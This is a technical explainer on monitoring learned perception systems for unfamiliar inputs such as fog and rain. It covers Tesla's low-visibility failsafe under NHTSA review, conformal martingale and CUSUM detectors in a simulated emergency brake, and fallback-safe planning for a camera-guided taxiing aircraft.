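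A network's confidence that the road is clear may need to fall only slightly when fog blinds its cameras. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stopped vehicle blocks the lane on one stretch of road in 100, and that the object detector misses 1% of such vehicles in clear weather. If it returns no box in clear weather, the chance that a vehicle is there is about one in 10,000. In fog so thick that the image shows nothing, the absence of a box is no evidence either way, so the chance remains one in 100. A network that estimated both probabilities perfectly would be 99.99% sure of a clear road in good weather and 99% sure in fog. Both figures are reassuringly high, but the chance of an undetected vehicle is about 100 times greater in fog.

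Real networks estimate such probabilities imperfectly, and object detectors usually do not output them at all. If the detector discards its box around a faint outline in fog, as it often does with unfamiliar objects, a monitor that scores only boxes cannot flag the outline. The monitor needs a separate estimate of whether the camera could have shown a vehicle if one had been there.

Tesla has not published how its monitor makes this estimate, but a letter from NHTSA gives some indication. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla and dated 2 July, asks about two components, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the size of the training set, the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust, the classification threshold, and the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and misses. The components therefore appear to be classifiers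 trained on labelled examples of poor visibility. Many anomaly detectors learn only what ordinary inputs look like. Compared with those detectors, a classifier trained on named conditions will probably be better at recognising those conditions but less likely to react to one that nobody labelled.

The threshold trades off false alarms against misses. NHTSA asks Tesla to list every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking or slowdowns related to visibility, and to describe any effect on the number of real cases missed.

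### The distance a car covers before the driver takes over

An alarm also has to come early enough. The July letter divides the process into intervals and asks Tesla for the length of each one:

- from the moment an obscurity, such as a fog bank, first comes into view until the system recognises it;
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or to disengage;
- from the initial detection until the driver receives an alert;
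- from the alert until the system disengages.

Tesla's figures are not public, so the times in the example below are assumptions. The car travels at 30 metres a second, which is 108 km/h or 67 mph. The decision to disengage happens during the last two intervals, so it adds no extra distance.

| Interval | Assumed time | Distance | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscurity appears to system recognises it | 2 s | 60 m | 60 m |
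| Recognition to alert | 0.5 s | 15 m | 75 m |
| Alert to disengagement | 3 s | 90 m | 165 m |

The driver can brake before the system disengages. If the driver starts to brake 2.5 seconds after the alert, the car will already have travelled 150 metres since the fog came into view. Braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, takes another 64 metres, so the car stops after 214 metres.

Suppose a stopped vehicle stands 150 metres beyond the point where the fog came into view, and the driver can't see it before the alert. If the system takes two seconds to recognise the fog, the car hits the vehicle at full speed, because the driver is only starting to brake. If recognition takes one second, the driver has 30 metres to brake and the car hits at about 79 km/h. With instant recognition, the impact speed falls to about 28 km/h. An alert "immediately before the crash" may come too late to help.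 If it came one second before, when the car is 30 metres away, it would not change the impact speed, because this driver needs 2.5 seconds to react.

The car could act before the driver does. NHTSA also asks whether it slows, brakes or steers at or before disengagement. If the car in the example began to slow gently, at 2 metres per second squared, as soon as it recognised the fog, it would stop after about 182 metres instead of 214. But slowing in fog can cause a collision from behind.

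Tesla's software has the least control over the driver's reaction time, although the design of the alert affects it. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to know why, and whether Tesla studied how the change affects drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. A driver who is looking away from the screen may miss a silent yellow message even if the monitor has correctly detected the loss of visibility.

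Drivers may also be slower to react if they believe the car needs no help. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk answered a user who asked about texting while FSD was driving: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

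Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* describes how drivers become less vigilant when a system usually works, which researchers call automation complacency. It also reports that on 13 October 2026, a Tesla in Fairfield, California, hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing so far connects the crash to poor visibility. If the driver's account is correct, however, he would not have seen a visual alert.

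### Radar, and Tesla's case for cameras alone

When a camera's picture is washed out, adding a second camera or running an ensemble of networks on the same picture may still give the wrong result that the road is clear. A second kind of sensor helps because different conditions impair it. Sun glare does not affect automotive radar, and its waves, about four millimetres long, pass through fog and dust with little loss because the droplets and particles are much smaller than the wavelength. Radar also measures distance and relative speed directly.

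Radar can help even if the planner normally relies on the cameras. If the radar receives a strong echo from 80 metres ahead while the camera network detects nothing in the lane, the system can raise an alarm based on that disagreement, without needing labelled examples of fog. If the radar is detailed enough, it could also support a fallback that needs no camera. Researchers have tested this idea on taxiing aircraft.

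Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* argues that Tesla should have kept radar, and claims that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. The claim overstates lidar's performance, because lidar uses light and loses range in fog. *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, says that Waymo's robotaxis combine 13 cameras with four lidars and six radars. Those robotaxis have still had trouble with flooded roads, which shows that more sensors do not guarantee an adequate response to what they detect.

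Musk objects that adding ordinary radar to cameras makes the system worse. In messages that Electrek published, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but wrote that no such radar existed. He argued that, given the radar available, "the probability of safety will be higher with pure vision". The journalist who received the messages replied that high-definition radars did exist, but Musk did not answer that point.

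The objection reflects a real engineering problem. Conventional radar measures direction coarsely, so it can confuse a stopped car with a bridge or a metal sign, and a car that brakes for every such echo will often brake unnecessarily. But Musk's argument concerns safety averaged over all driving. Dropping radar could reduce false braking on clear days while removing the only sensor that works in thick fog.

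Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and has asked for the related messages, tests and data. The document is not public, but Electrek guesses from the title that it shows radar catches hazards that cameras miss.

According to NHTSA's summary of an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described what it calls "direct photon-counting" as a breakthrough that eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. This could recover detail that processing discards in very bright areas, as long as the light has not saturated the sensor. It should help less with fog and dust, which scatter the light before it reaches the lens.

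NHTSA has asked for the test results and for an assessment of whether photon-counting would have improved the response in each crash. It also asks whether Tesla adjusted the monitor's thresholds when it introduced photon-counting. A threshold chosen for one kind of camera input may be wrong for another. Montoya and colleagues' experiments showed a similar problem, in which a scoring method that worked with one object detector failed with another.

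Tesla's broader defence is its safety record. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) reports Tesla's figure of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Tesla more often cites the US average, which it puts at about 699,000 miles, but critics object that this comparison mixes different crash definitions and driving conditions. Even the comparison within Tesla's fleet is weak evidence of how well the monitor works, because it averages over all weather and drivers may switch FSD off when they can't see well. CTV News' *U.S. to probe Tesla's ‘Full Self-Driving’ system after pedestrian killed* notes that Tesla has repeatedly said FSD cannot drive itself, which leaves the driver responsible when visibility is poor.

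### The case since July 2026

NHTSA has not established a defect. In its July letter it still used the term "alleged defect", and news reports up to early December 2026 mention neither a recall nor a closure of the case. Tesla had until 12 August to answer the letter's 24 requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon-counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the details of each crash. The request about the intervals was still due on 12 August.

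The public may never learn the real times. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of its first answers secret permanently, arguing that competitors could use them to improve their own technology. It made the same request in December 2025 for data on 22 reported incidents. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), one answer from the summer of 2025 has no public version because Tesla requested confidentiality for all of it.

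## An emergency brake that adds up evidence from frame to frame

Tesla's timings are confidential, but researchers who test a monitor in a simulator can publish every alarm and delay. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) did this for a learned emergency brake in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their networks are small by today's standards, and later tests exposed weaknesses in the monitor. But the paper shows clearly how a monitor can combine evidence from several images before raising an alarm, and where the mathematics behind this stops applying to video.

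### The brake and the rain

The simulated car approaches a stopped car at 90 to 100 km/h, starting about 100 metres away. A perception network estimates the remaining distance from a camera image twenty times a second. A controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) uses this estimate and the car's speed to set the braking force, aiming to stop one to three metres short. In ordinary conditions, the estimate is off by about half a metre on average. In one example run, the car stops after seven seconds, 1.98 metres short.

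The anomaly is rain. CARLA has a precipitation setting from 0 to 100, and Cai and Koutsoukos trained the perception network only on values up to 20. In the test runs the setting rises gradually, and in some it passes 20. The simulated rain changes the image but not the tyres' grip, so it can lead to a crash only through perception errors. In one run the setting passes 20 after two seconds, the distance error grows to almost 11 metres, and the car hits the obstacle.

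### Scoring one image

The monitor learns from the same 8,160 images as the perception network, and the paper tests two kinds of anomaly score. One comes from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image into a shorter list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Its score is the squared reconstruction error, which is high for heavy rain because the VAE was trained only on dry or slightly wet scenes. The other comes from a one-class network, which learns to map ordinary images close to a central point. Its score is the squared distance from that point.

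The monitor converts each score into a p-value, the share of ordinary calibration images that score at least as high. If 20 of the paper's 2,040 calibration images score at least as high as a new image, the new image has a p-value of about 0.01. On ordinary data the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 1% of images have a p-value of 0.01 or less. Raising an alarm at every such image would be the same as using a conformal threshold, and at 20 images a second it would produce about 720 false alarms an hour.

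### A bet against ordinary data

A monitor can do better by combining p-values from many images. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, describe the standard method as a series of bets. A gambler starts with a total of 1 and bets that the data are not ordinary. In one version, the power martingale, each p-value p multiplies the total by

e × p^(e − 1),

where e is a number between 0 and 1 that the gambler fixes in advance. With e = 0.5 the factor is 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the total by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it.

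The bet is fair if the data are ordinary. When p falls evenly between 0 and 1, the average factor is

∫₀¹ e p^(e − 1) dp = 1,

because the integral of e p^(e − 1) is p^e, which rises from 0 to 1. If each p-value is also independent of the earlier ones, the expected total stays at 1 however many images arrive. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale, and one built from conformal p-values is a conformal test martingale.

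Three images in a row with p = 0.01 take the total from 1 to 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Ville's inequality limits the probability of reaching such a high total by chance. Suppose the gambler stops as soon as the total reaches 100. No stopping rule makes a fair game profitable, so the expected final total is at most 1. If the gambler reached 100 more than 1% of the time, those wins alone would add more than 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the expected total, which is impossible. The chance of ever reaching 100 on exchangeable ordinary data is therefore at most 1%, even if the monitor runs for years.

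The best value of e depends on how small the p-values will be, which nobody knows in advance. Cai and Koutsoukos avoid the choice by averaging the totals for all values of e between 0 and 1, and the average is still a fair game. The thesis *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) traces the underlying idea to the sequential tests that Abraham Wald published in 1945.

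### Restarting the count

The running total usually shrinks on ordinary data, which can delay a later alarm. Its expected value is 1, but this average combines rare large increases with many small decreases. With e = 0.5, an ordinary image multiplies the total by a geometric average of about 0.82, so after 1,000 ordinary images, or 50 seconds of driving, the total is around 10⁻⁸⁴. The monitor would then need 123 consecutive images with p = 0.01 to reach 100, which takes more than six seconds. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the delay of such a test can grow in proportion to the time before the change.

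The cumulative sum (CUSUM) rule, which dates from 1954, solves this by restarting the total at 1 whenever it falls below 1. Engineers usually write it with logarithms, so that the monitor adds instead of multiplying:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log of the factor for image t).

The monitor raises an alarm when S reaches the logarithm of the threshold. Since the gambler now gets fresh money after every loss, Ville's limit no longer applies, and a false alarm will eventually occur. The threshold instead guarantees a minimum average time until the first false alarm. A threshold of 100 guarantees an average of at least 100 images, which is only five seconds. The threshold has to be 72,000 to guarantee an average of at least an hour, and seven images with p = 0.01 are enough to reach it, because 5⁷ = 78,125.

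The table compares the rules on a brief glitch and on a lasting shift. Both begin after 1,000 typical ordinary images, and every unusual image has p = 0.01.

| Alarm rule | False alarms on independent ordinary images | Glitch of three images | Lasting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any image with p ≤ 0.01 | About 720 an hour | Alarm at the first image | Alarm at the first image |
| Running total reaches 100 | At most a 1% chance of one ever | No alarm | Alarm after 123 images (6.2 s) |
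| CUSUM, threshold 72,000 | First one after an hour or more, on average | No alarm | Alarm after 7 images (0.35 s) |

Making false alarms rarer adds little delay when the anomaly is obvious. Raising the average time between false alarms from one hour to 1,000 hours increases the number of images needed from seven to 12, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the threshold. The added delay is longer when the anomaly is faint. If every unusual image has p = 0.1, the factor is only 1.58, and reaching the one-hour threshold takes 25 images. If the p-values never fall below 0.25, the total never grows.

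Bhattacharyya and Ramdas show how to restart without giving up Ville's limit. The gambler divides the initial stake into portions and reserves one for each moment at which a change might begin. The portions add up to no more than 1, so the argument about a fair game still holds, and the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time before the change. In one simulation, restarting this way cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas also prove that no method can improve on this logarithmic growth for changes that come late in a long series of independent observations. They warn that a long average time between false alarms can be misleading, because a monitor may often raise one early and still have a long average if the remaining runs go long enough without one.

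### What the brake's monitor did

The VAE version of the monitor uses the martingale within each image and CUSUM across images. A VAE involves some randomness, so it can produce N slightly different reconstructions of the same image. The monitor computes a p-value for each reconstruction and combines them into a total M for the image. Then it updates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log Mₜ − δ)

and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. The allowance δ makes S fall again when images are ordinary.

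With N = 10, one of the tested settings is δ = 6 and τ = 156. Suppose log M jumps to 30 during a glitch, so that each image adds 24 to S. After five images S is 120, and if log M then returns to 0, S takes another 20 images to fall back to zero. If log M instead stays at 30, S passes 156 at the seventh image. A real glitch occurred in an ordinary run when the VAE could not reconstruct a speed-limit sign, and S rose, then fell after the car passed the sign.

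The one-class network gives only one score per image. Its version of the monitor multiplies the factors from the last N images, without using CUSUM, and raises an alarm when the logarithm of the product exceeds τ.

Cai and Koutsoukos tested both versions on 200 runs. The rain setting stayed below 20 in 108 runs and exceeded 20 in the other 92. The table gives one of the reported settings for each N.

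| Score | N | False alarms | Misses | Average delay | Median computing time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 5 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.99 s | 18.7 ms |
| VAE | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.93 s | 37.4 ms |
| VAE | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.92 s | 75.2 ms |
| One-class | 5 | 1 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 1.04 s | 2.2 ms |
| One-class | 10 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.89 s | 2.2 ms |
| One-class | 20 | 0 of 108 | 0 of 92 | 0.66 s | 2.2 ms |

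The other settings also show the trade-off between false alarms and delay. For the one-class network with N = 10, lowering τ from 14 to 12 shortened the average delay from 0.89 to 0.72 seconds but caused one false alarm.

Images arrive every 50 milliseconds, so the VAE with N = 20 cannot keep up, although the paper describes all the computing times as much smaller than the interval between images. The one-class network is faster than the perception network it monitors, which takes about 4 milliseconds.

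The absence of false alarms is only weak evidence that the monitor rarely raises them. The 108 runs lasted about seven seconds each, which adds up to less than 13 minutes of ordinary driving. A monitor that averages 14 false alarms an hour would raise none in about 5% of tests that short. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose the thresholds by searching for settings with a short enough delay, and they don't mention using a separate set of runs for this search.

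It is also hard to judge safety from the delay. The delay is measured from when the rain setting passes 20, but the rain thickens slowly, so for part of that time the picture has hardly changed. But a car at 97 km/h covers 25 metres in 0.93 seconds. Cai and Koutsoukos stopped each simulation at the alarm, so the experiment does not show whether braking at that moment would have prevented the collisions.

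They also tested an end-to-end driving network on a road with black lines painted on it to mislead the car. The monitor raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the car crashed in only 69. In the other 36, the network drove without crashing even though the input was unfamiliar.

*Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) uses saliency maps to try to reduce such unnecessary alarms. These maps estimate how much each pixel contributes to the perception network's output, and the monitor gives more weight to reconstruction errors in pixels that contribute more. This weakened the effect of the speed-limit sign but lengthened the average delay from 0.93 to 1.17 seconds for the VAE with N = 10.

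The 2022 paper also includes a test on real recordings from Ford. The networks learned from cloudy motorway driving and were then shown sunny residential streets. The monitor raised no false alarms in 50 ordinary sequences and missed at most one of the 50 unfamiliar ones, with average detection delays between about 1.4 and 2.3 seconds. These anomalies were fairly easy to detect because both the weather and the road type had changed.

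### Where the guarantee breaks down

Ville's inequality requires p-values that are independent and evenly spread on ordinary data. Scores from consecutive video frames are correlated, so their p-values don't meet this requirement, and the martingale can grow several times on what is really a single observation. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledged in 2020 that on a long sequence of correlated frames the martingale would keep growing even when nothing was wrong.

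Drawing several reconstructions of one frame was meant to avoid this problem. The 2020 paper argued that the reconstructions were exchangeable and that their p-values were therefore independent and uniform. In the 2022 version, Cai and Koutsoukos withdrew the claim that the p-values were independent and uniform, because all N reconstructions depend on the same input image. An ordinary image that is hard to reconstruct will get a low p-value for every reconstruction.

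As a simplified case, suppose all ten reconstructions of an image get the same p-value and the monitor uses e = 0.5. The image's total is then (0.5/√p)¹⁰, which reaches 100 whenever p is below about 0.0995. About 10% of ordinary images would therefore reach this threshold, although Ville's inequality is supposed to limit that share to 1%. In the 2022 paper, the values of M for ordinary and rainy images overlapped by about 32%, so M alone would have caused many false alarms, and they fell close to zero only after CUSUM was added. The VAE monitor's low false alarm count thus came from CUSUM and well-chosen thresholds, not from Ville's inequality.

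The one-class version instead relies on a short window, on the argument that frames within half a second differ mainly by random noise and are nearly exchangeable. *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) also uses a short window. In the 2022 paper, Cai and Koutsoukos choose the window length from the correlation between scores, but concede that the p-values inside it may still be dependent.

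The paper's results suggest that the dependence between frames is strong. With N = 20 and τ = 16 (presumably on a natural-log scale), the total has to reach about 8.9 million to trigger an alarm. On exchangeable data, the chance of this is at most about one in 8.9 million per window. The 108 ordinary runs contain roughly 15,000 windows, so the expected number of false alarms is below 0.002, but the test produced one. Correlated frames are the likely cause. Another possible cause is the paper's formula for the p-value, which leaves the new image out of the count. An image that scores higher than all 2,040 calibration images therefore gets p = 0, which makes the factor infinite. The usual formula includes the new image, so p cannot fall below 1/2,041.

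### Later tests and replacements

In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) tested the VAE monitor on other simulated conditions in CARLA. It barely beat guessing, with an AUROC of 0.52 for fog, 0.53 for snow and 0.51 for night. They were comparing it with their own method, which scored between 0.97 and 1.00, and they had added the weather with image-editing software. Even so, these figures differ greatly from the 2020 results. The original thresholds had been tuned on one kind of rain during one manoeuvre.

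The VAE monitor also did poorly when the camera froze and kept sending the same image. Each image is ordinary by itself, so CODiT scores windows of 16 images instead. It speeds up, reverses or shuffles a window, and a network trained on ordinary driving has to identify which change was made. The network can't identify a reversal in a frozen sequence because reversing it changes nothing, and CODiT uses the resulting error to detect the anomaly.

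CODiT takes only one window from each calibration drive to keep its calibration data independent. The CARLA experiment had 13 calibration drives, so no single p-value could be lower than 1/14. To get a more decisive result, the method combines 20 p-values from different random alterations. The proof assumes these are independent, although they all describe the same window. This looks like the same problem as with repeated reconstructions. Kaur and colleagues add that a guarantee for a whole sequence would need a fresh calibration set for every input. That is too slow for real-time use, so they reuse the same sets.

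A martingale can also miss a very large change even when its assumptions hold. *Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs an example with two correlated quantities, x and y, and a score based on how well y fits the value predicted from x. When the averages of x and y moved from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the martingale grew beyond 10²⁵⁵. When they moved much further, to (20, 10), it did not grow at all, because y still had its usual relation to x. This was arguably correct for a monitor of prediction errors, since predictions of y from x remained just as accurate, but it would be a serious failure for a monitor meant to detect unfamiliar surroundings. Adding a score for the distance from the usual averages made the change detectable.

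Prinster and colleagues address the opposite problem, alarms about harmless changes. Their weighted conformal martingales adapt to mild shifts by reweighting the calibration data. Suppose a fifth of the calibration images show rain, but half of the incoming images do. The monitor counts each rainy calibration image 2.5 times and each dry one 0.625 times, so rain no longer looks rare. If the rain is heavier than in any calibration image, reweighting cannot compensate, and the martingale should grow. In a test with artificially brightened photographs, an ordinary martingale raised an alarm at the mildest level, where more than half of the images were unaltered. The weighted one raised no alarm at that level but did at the most severe.

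The weighted martingale would be difficult to apply to the emergency brake. It scores prediction errors, so it needs the correct answer for each input, and a car with only a camera has no independent measurement of the distance. The guarantee also excludes most video. Prinster and colleagues found that earlier versions of their theorem were wrong and added a condition they call bag sufficiency, which allows each new observation to depend on which values came before but not on their order. Order matters in video because a frame resembles the one just before it much more than one from a minute earlier.

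## Aircraft taxiing with a camera and a fallback plan

Cai and Koutsoukos did not test whether an alarm prevents a crash, which depends on what the vehicle can still do once a component has failed. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed the controller, monitor and fallback together in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, and tested them on a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera. In model predictive control (MPC), a controller repeatedly optimises a short plan, carries out its first step and plans again.

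### The taxiing task

The aircraft rolls down a runway at about 5 metres a second in X-Plane 11, a photorealistic flight simulator. A small neural network uses a greyscale camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the runway. The controller uses these estimates to steer and has to keep the aircraft within 6 metres of the centre line. Other sensors measure the speed, and the paper assumes that they never fail. But the aircraft's position can't be determined from speed alone, so nothing on board can replace the network's estimates.

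The network learned from 40,000 labelled images, all taken on clear mornings. In a first demonstration without a fallback, rain began 20 seconds into each of 20 runs. The estimates were good until the rain began but deteriorated immediately, and the aircraft ran off the runway every time.

### Why the fallback has to exist before the alarm

The fallback is to brake to a stop. Whether the aircraft has enough room to do that depends on decisions made while the camera was still working.

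Even a monitor that works perfectly can raise an alarm too late for any safe action. Suppose an aircraft is taxiing at 10 metres a second and is 26 metres from a parked vehicle, an obstacle that the paper's taxiing task does not include. It plans to steer around the vehicle, which it can do only with the camera. It replans once a second and can brake at 2 metres per second squared. The aircraft covers 10 metres before the next image arrives. That image is useless, and the monitor raises an alarm at once. The aircraft now has 16 metres left but needs 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres to stop, so it hits the vehicle at 6 metres a second.

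If the aircraft were 26 metres from the vehicle and moving at 8 metres a second, it would travel 8 metres before the alarm and another 16 while braking. It would stop 2 metres short of the vehicle, which allows for error in the estimated distance. The controller therefore has to slow the aircraft to 8 metres a second before it gets within 26 metres of the vehicle, even when nothing is wrong, and this makes ordinary trips slower.

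Sinha and colleagues demonstrated the same point with a simplified simulated drone that had to cross a road 2 metres wide, with landing on either side as its fallback. One controller followed its usual route and computed a landing plan only after the camera failed, too late to avoid crash-landing on the road. The fallback-safe controller slowed down while it could still land on the near side, and crossed once it had a plan that reached the far side. In a second scenario, the camera failed while the drone was landing. A controller with no fallback crashed, while the fallback-safe one climbed away. The fallback-safe controller had a perfect monitor in both scenarios, so these experiments test only the planning.

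### Two plans with the same first step

Let xₜ be the aircraft's true state at step t, meaning its position, heading and speed, and let x̂ₜ be the estimated state. The perception error is eₜ = xₜ − x̂ₜ. Engineers choose a set E of errors that the controller must tolerate, and any error outside it counts as a perception fault. For taxiing, an error is in E if

|position error| ≤ 1.3 m and |heading error| ≤ 7°.

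At every step the controller computes two plans. The nominal plan follows the centre line with the help of the camera, and the fallback plan uses only the measurements that survive a camera failure. To check the fallback plan, the controller works out the set Rₖ of all states the aircraft could be in after k steps of it, given any error in E and any disturbance, such as wind, within known limits. The plan is acceptable only if

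Rₖ ⊆ X for k = 0, …, T, and R₍T+1₎ ⊆ X_R.

X is the set of permitted states, here those within 6 metres of the centre line. X_R is the recovery set, which contains states where the aircraft can stay safe indefinitely without the camera, such as standing still on the runway with the brakes on. In the taxiing test, the controller planned five seconds ahead in one-second steps.

The two plans must also start with the same action, so that the controller can still follow either one after taking it. If the next image causes no alarm, the controller makes two new plans. If the image causes an alarm, the controller ignores the new estimate and carries out the rest of the old fallback plan, which is based on the last trusted estimate.

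If a fallback plan exists at the start of the run, one will exist at every later step while errors stay within E. The controller can always follow the rest of its previous fallback plan and then stay in the recovery set for one more step, which may be a poor plan but satisfies the constraints. This argument has a small gap in the taxiing case, because an estimation error can make a safely stopped aircraft appear to be outside the recovery set. Sinha and colleagues close the gap by also triggering the fallback whenever the controller finds no acceptable plan.

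Many earlier "safety filters" compare a learned system's actions with those of a backup that never uses learned components, and intervene whenever the two conflict too much. Sinha and colleagues call this a zero-confidence view. The approach would not work well for taxiing, because the aircraft cannot follow the centre line without its network.

### What the controller can tolerate

The set E determines how carefully the aircraft has to taxi and how often the monitor should stop it. At the paper's speed, and with an assumed braking rate of 1 metre per second squared, the aircraft covers 5 metres before the next image and 12.5 metres while braking. Under the paper's error limits, its heading may be off by 7 degrees, which would make it drift about 2.1 metres sideways over those 17.5 metres. Its position may already be wrong by 1.3 metres, so it could stop 3.4 metres from where the controller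 expects. An aircraft that appears to point straight down the runway therefore has an acceptable fallback plan only if its estimated distance from the centre line is at most 2.6 metres.

If engineers doubled both limits, to 2.6 metres and 14 degrees, the possible deviation would be 6.8 metres. The aircraft would then have no acceptable plan at this speed, even on the centre line, and would have to taxi more slowly. At 3 metres a second, the deviation falls to 4.4 metres. Tighter limits would allow faster taxiing but would make the aircraft stop for harmless errors.

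This gives the monitor something more useful to detect than unfamiliar images. Light rain is unfamiliar to a network trained only on clear mornings, but it is a problem for this controller only if it pushes the error beyond 1.3 metres or 7 degrees.

### An alarm threshold set from failures

The monitor can't observe the perception error, because that would require knowing the true position. It has only an anomaly score aₜ, the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same clear mornings. Sinha and colleagues use conformal calibration to link this score to the perception error. They calibrate on examples of perception faults to limit missed faults, whereas the procedure described earlier uses ordinary data to limit false alarms.

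They record complete runs in which the true position is known. From each run that contains a fault, they keep one number, the anomaly score at the first moment when the error leaves E. If m runs contain a fault, this gives m fault scores. For a chosen risk δ, and leaving aside ties, the monitor raises an alarm when

(number of fault scores above aₜ + 1)/(m + 1) ≤ 1 − δ.

With 29 fault scores and δ = 10%, the left side is at most 0.9 when no more than 26 of them are above aₜ, so the threshold is the third-lowest fault score. The score at the first fault of a new run can fall in any of 30 places among the old ones, and the monitor misses the fault in three of them, so the chance of a miss is 10%. The paper's general bound on this chance is δ + 1/(m + 1), about 13% here, because it allows for rounding.

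Each run supplies only one score, so the dependence between consecutive images doesn't invalidate the calibration, as in Ward and colleagues' calibration on whole runs. The guarantee only needs to cover the first fault, not every image, because the aircraft is safe if the alarm comes by the time of that fault. This deadline leaves the monitor no time to add up evidence over several images, which is the approach Cai and Koutsoukos took.

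The calibration does not limit false alarms, so with an uninformative anomaly score the aircraft would keep stopping for no reason.

### The guarantee for a whole run

If the error stays within E until the alarm, the planning argument shows that the aircraft never leaves the permitted states, either before the alarm or during the fallback. The only remaining danger is a missed fault, and the calibration limits its probability. Together they give

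P(xₜ ∈ X for the whole run) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(m + 1) − TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of faults in the calibration runs and in use, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It is zero if the distributions match. To make them match, Sinha and colleagues collect the calibration runs with the same controller and in the same mix of conditions as in use. During these runs, a supervisor with access to the true position triggers the fallback at the first fault. The supervisor never misses a fault, so the aircraft is also safe during data collection. A simulator provides the true position, but on a real runway engineers would need an accurate independent way to measure it.

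The bound is conservative because it assumes every run contains a fault. If only a third of runs do, a 10% chance of missing a fault means at most about a 3% chance of an unsafe run.

### Results on the simulated runway

Sinha and colleagues used 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing. Every run started in clear weather with good visibility. With a probability of one third, conditions began to worsen after 13 to 19 seconds and reached their full severity within another five. There were seven types of disturbance:

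- darkness;
- motion blur;
- random image noise;
- rain;
- rain with motion blur;
- snow on the tarmac;
- falling snow with snow on the tarmac.

Severity ranged from a slight change to almost no visibility.

The share of missed faults stayed below the theoretical bound at every setting. False alarms were close to zero even when the total permitted risk, δ + 1/(m + 1), was only 5%. At a setting of 10%, the aircraft never left the runway. For the runs that triggered the fallback, Sinha and colleagues also simulated what would have happened without it. The aircraft would have failed in over 80% of them.

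The remaining stops, up to a fifth, were unnecessary. The false alarm rate can still be near zero because Sinha and colleagues count an alarm as false only if no perception fault occurs during the run. An aircraft can have a position error of more than 1.3 metres and still stay on the runway. They call this a weakness and suggest tuning monitors to detect only the faults that lead to failures.

They also stress that the method needs far less data than retraining, with 100 runs against 40,000 images. Runs and single images are different units, but the number of useful examples was indeed small. Only about a third of the 100 runs had bad weather, so probably no more than about 35 contained a fault. At least 20 must have contained one, because with fewer the 5% setting would have produced a constant alarm. So few examples make any one monitor's performance uncertain. With 29 fault scores and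 δ = 10%, the true miss rate would fall between about 3% and 20% in nine out of ten calibrations.

The taxiing test compared the method only with runs without a fallback, not with another controller or monitor. Taxiing is also an easy case for the planning method, because an aircraft rolling slowly along an empty runway can nearly always stop safely. The drone scenarios show more clearly why the controller has to plan its fallback in advance, but they don't involve a learned network.

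### Conditions for the guarantee

Engineers must specify how much error the controller can tolerate, and the proof assumes they know how the aircraft moves and how strong the disturbances can be. Even then, the controller can check every possible error exactly only if the equations of motion are linear. For nonlinear systems, such as the taxiing aircraft, the paper proposes checking a random sample of errors and disturbances, so the fallback plan's safety is verified only approximately.

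The calibration runs must resemble actual use, and they must contain failures. Sinha and colleagues have in mind a company that knows its system will soon face new conditions, such as when it takes an aircraft trained on American runways to Europe, and can afford some trial runs there. The guarantee offers little protection against conditions that nobody anticipated. If the aircraft met fog, which was not among the seven disturbances, the TV term could be close to 1, which would make the bound meaningless. The monitor might still react, since fog probably raises the reconstruction error, but there would be no guarantee of how often.

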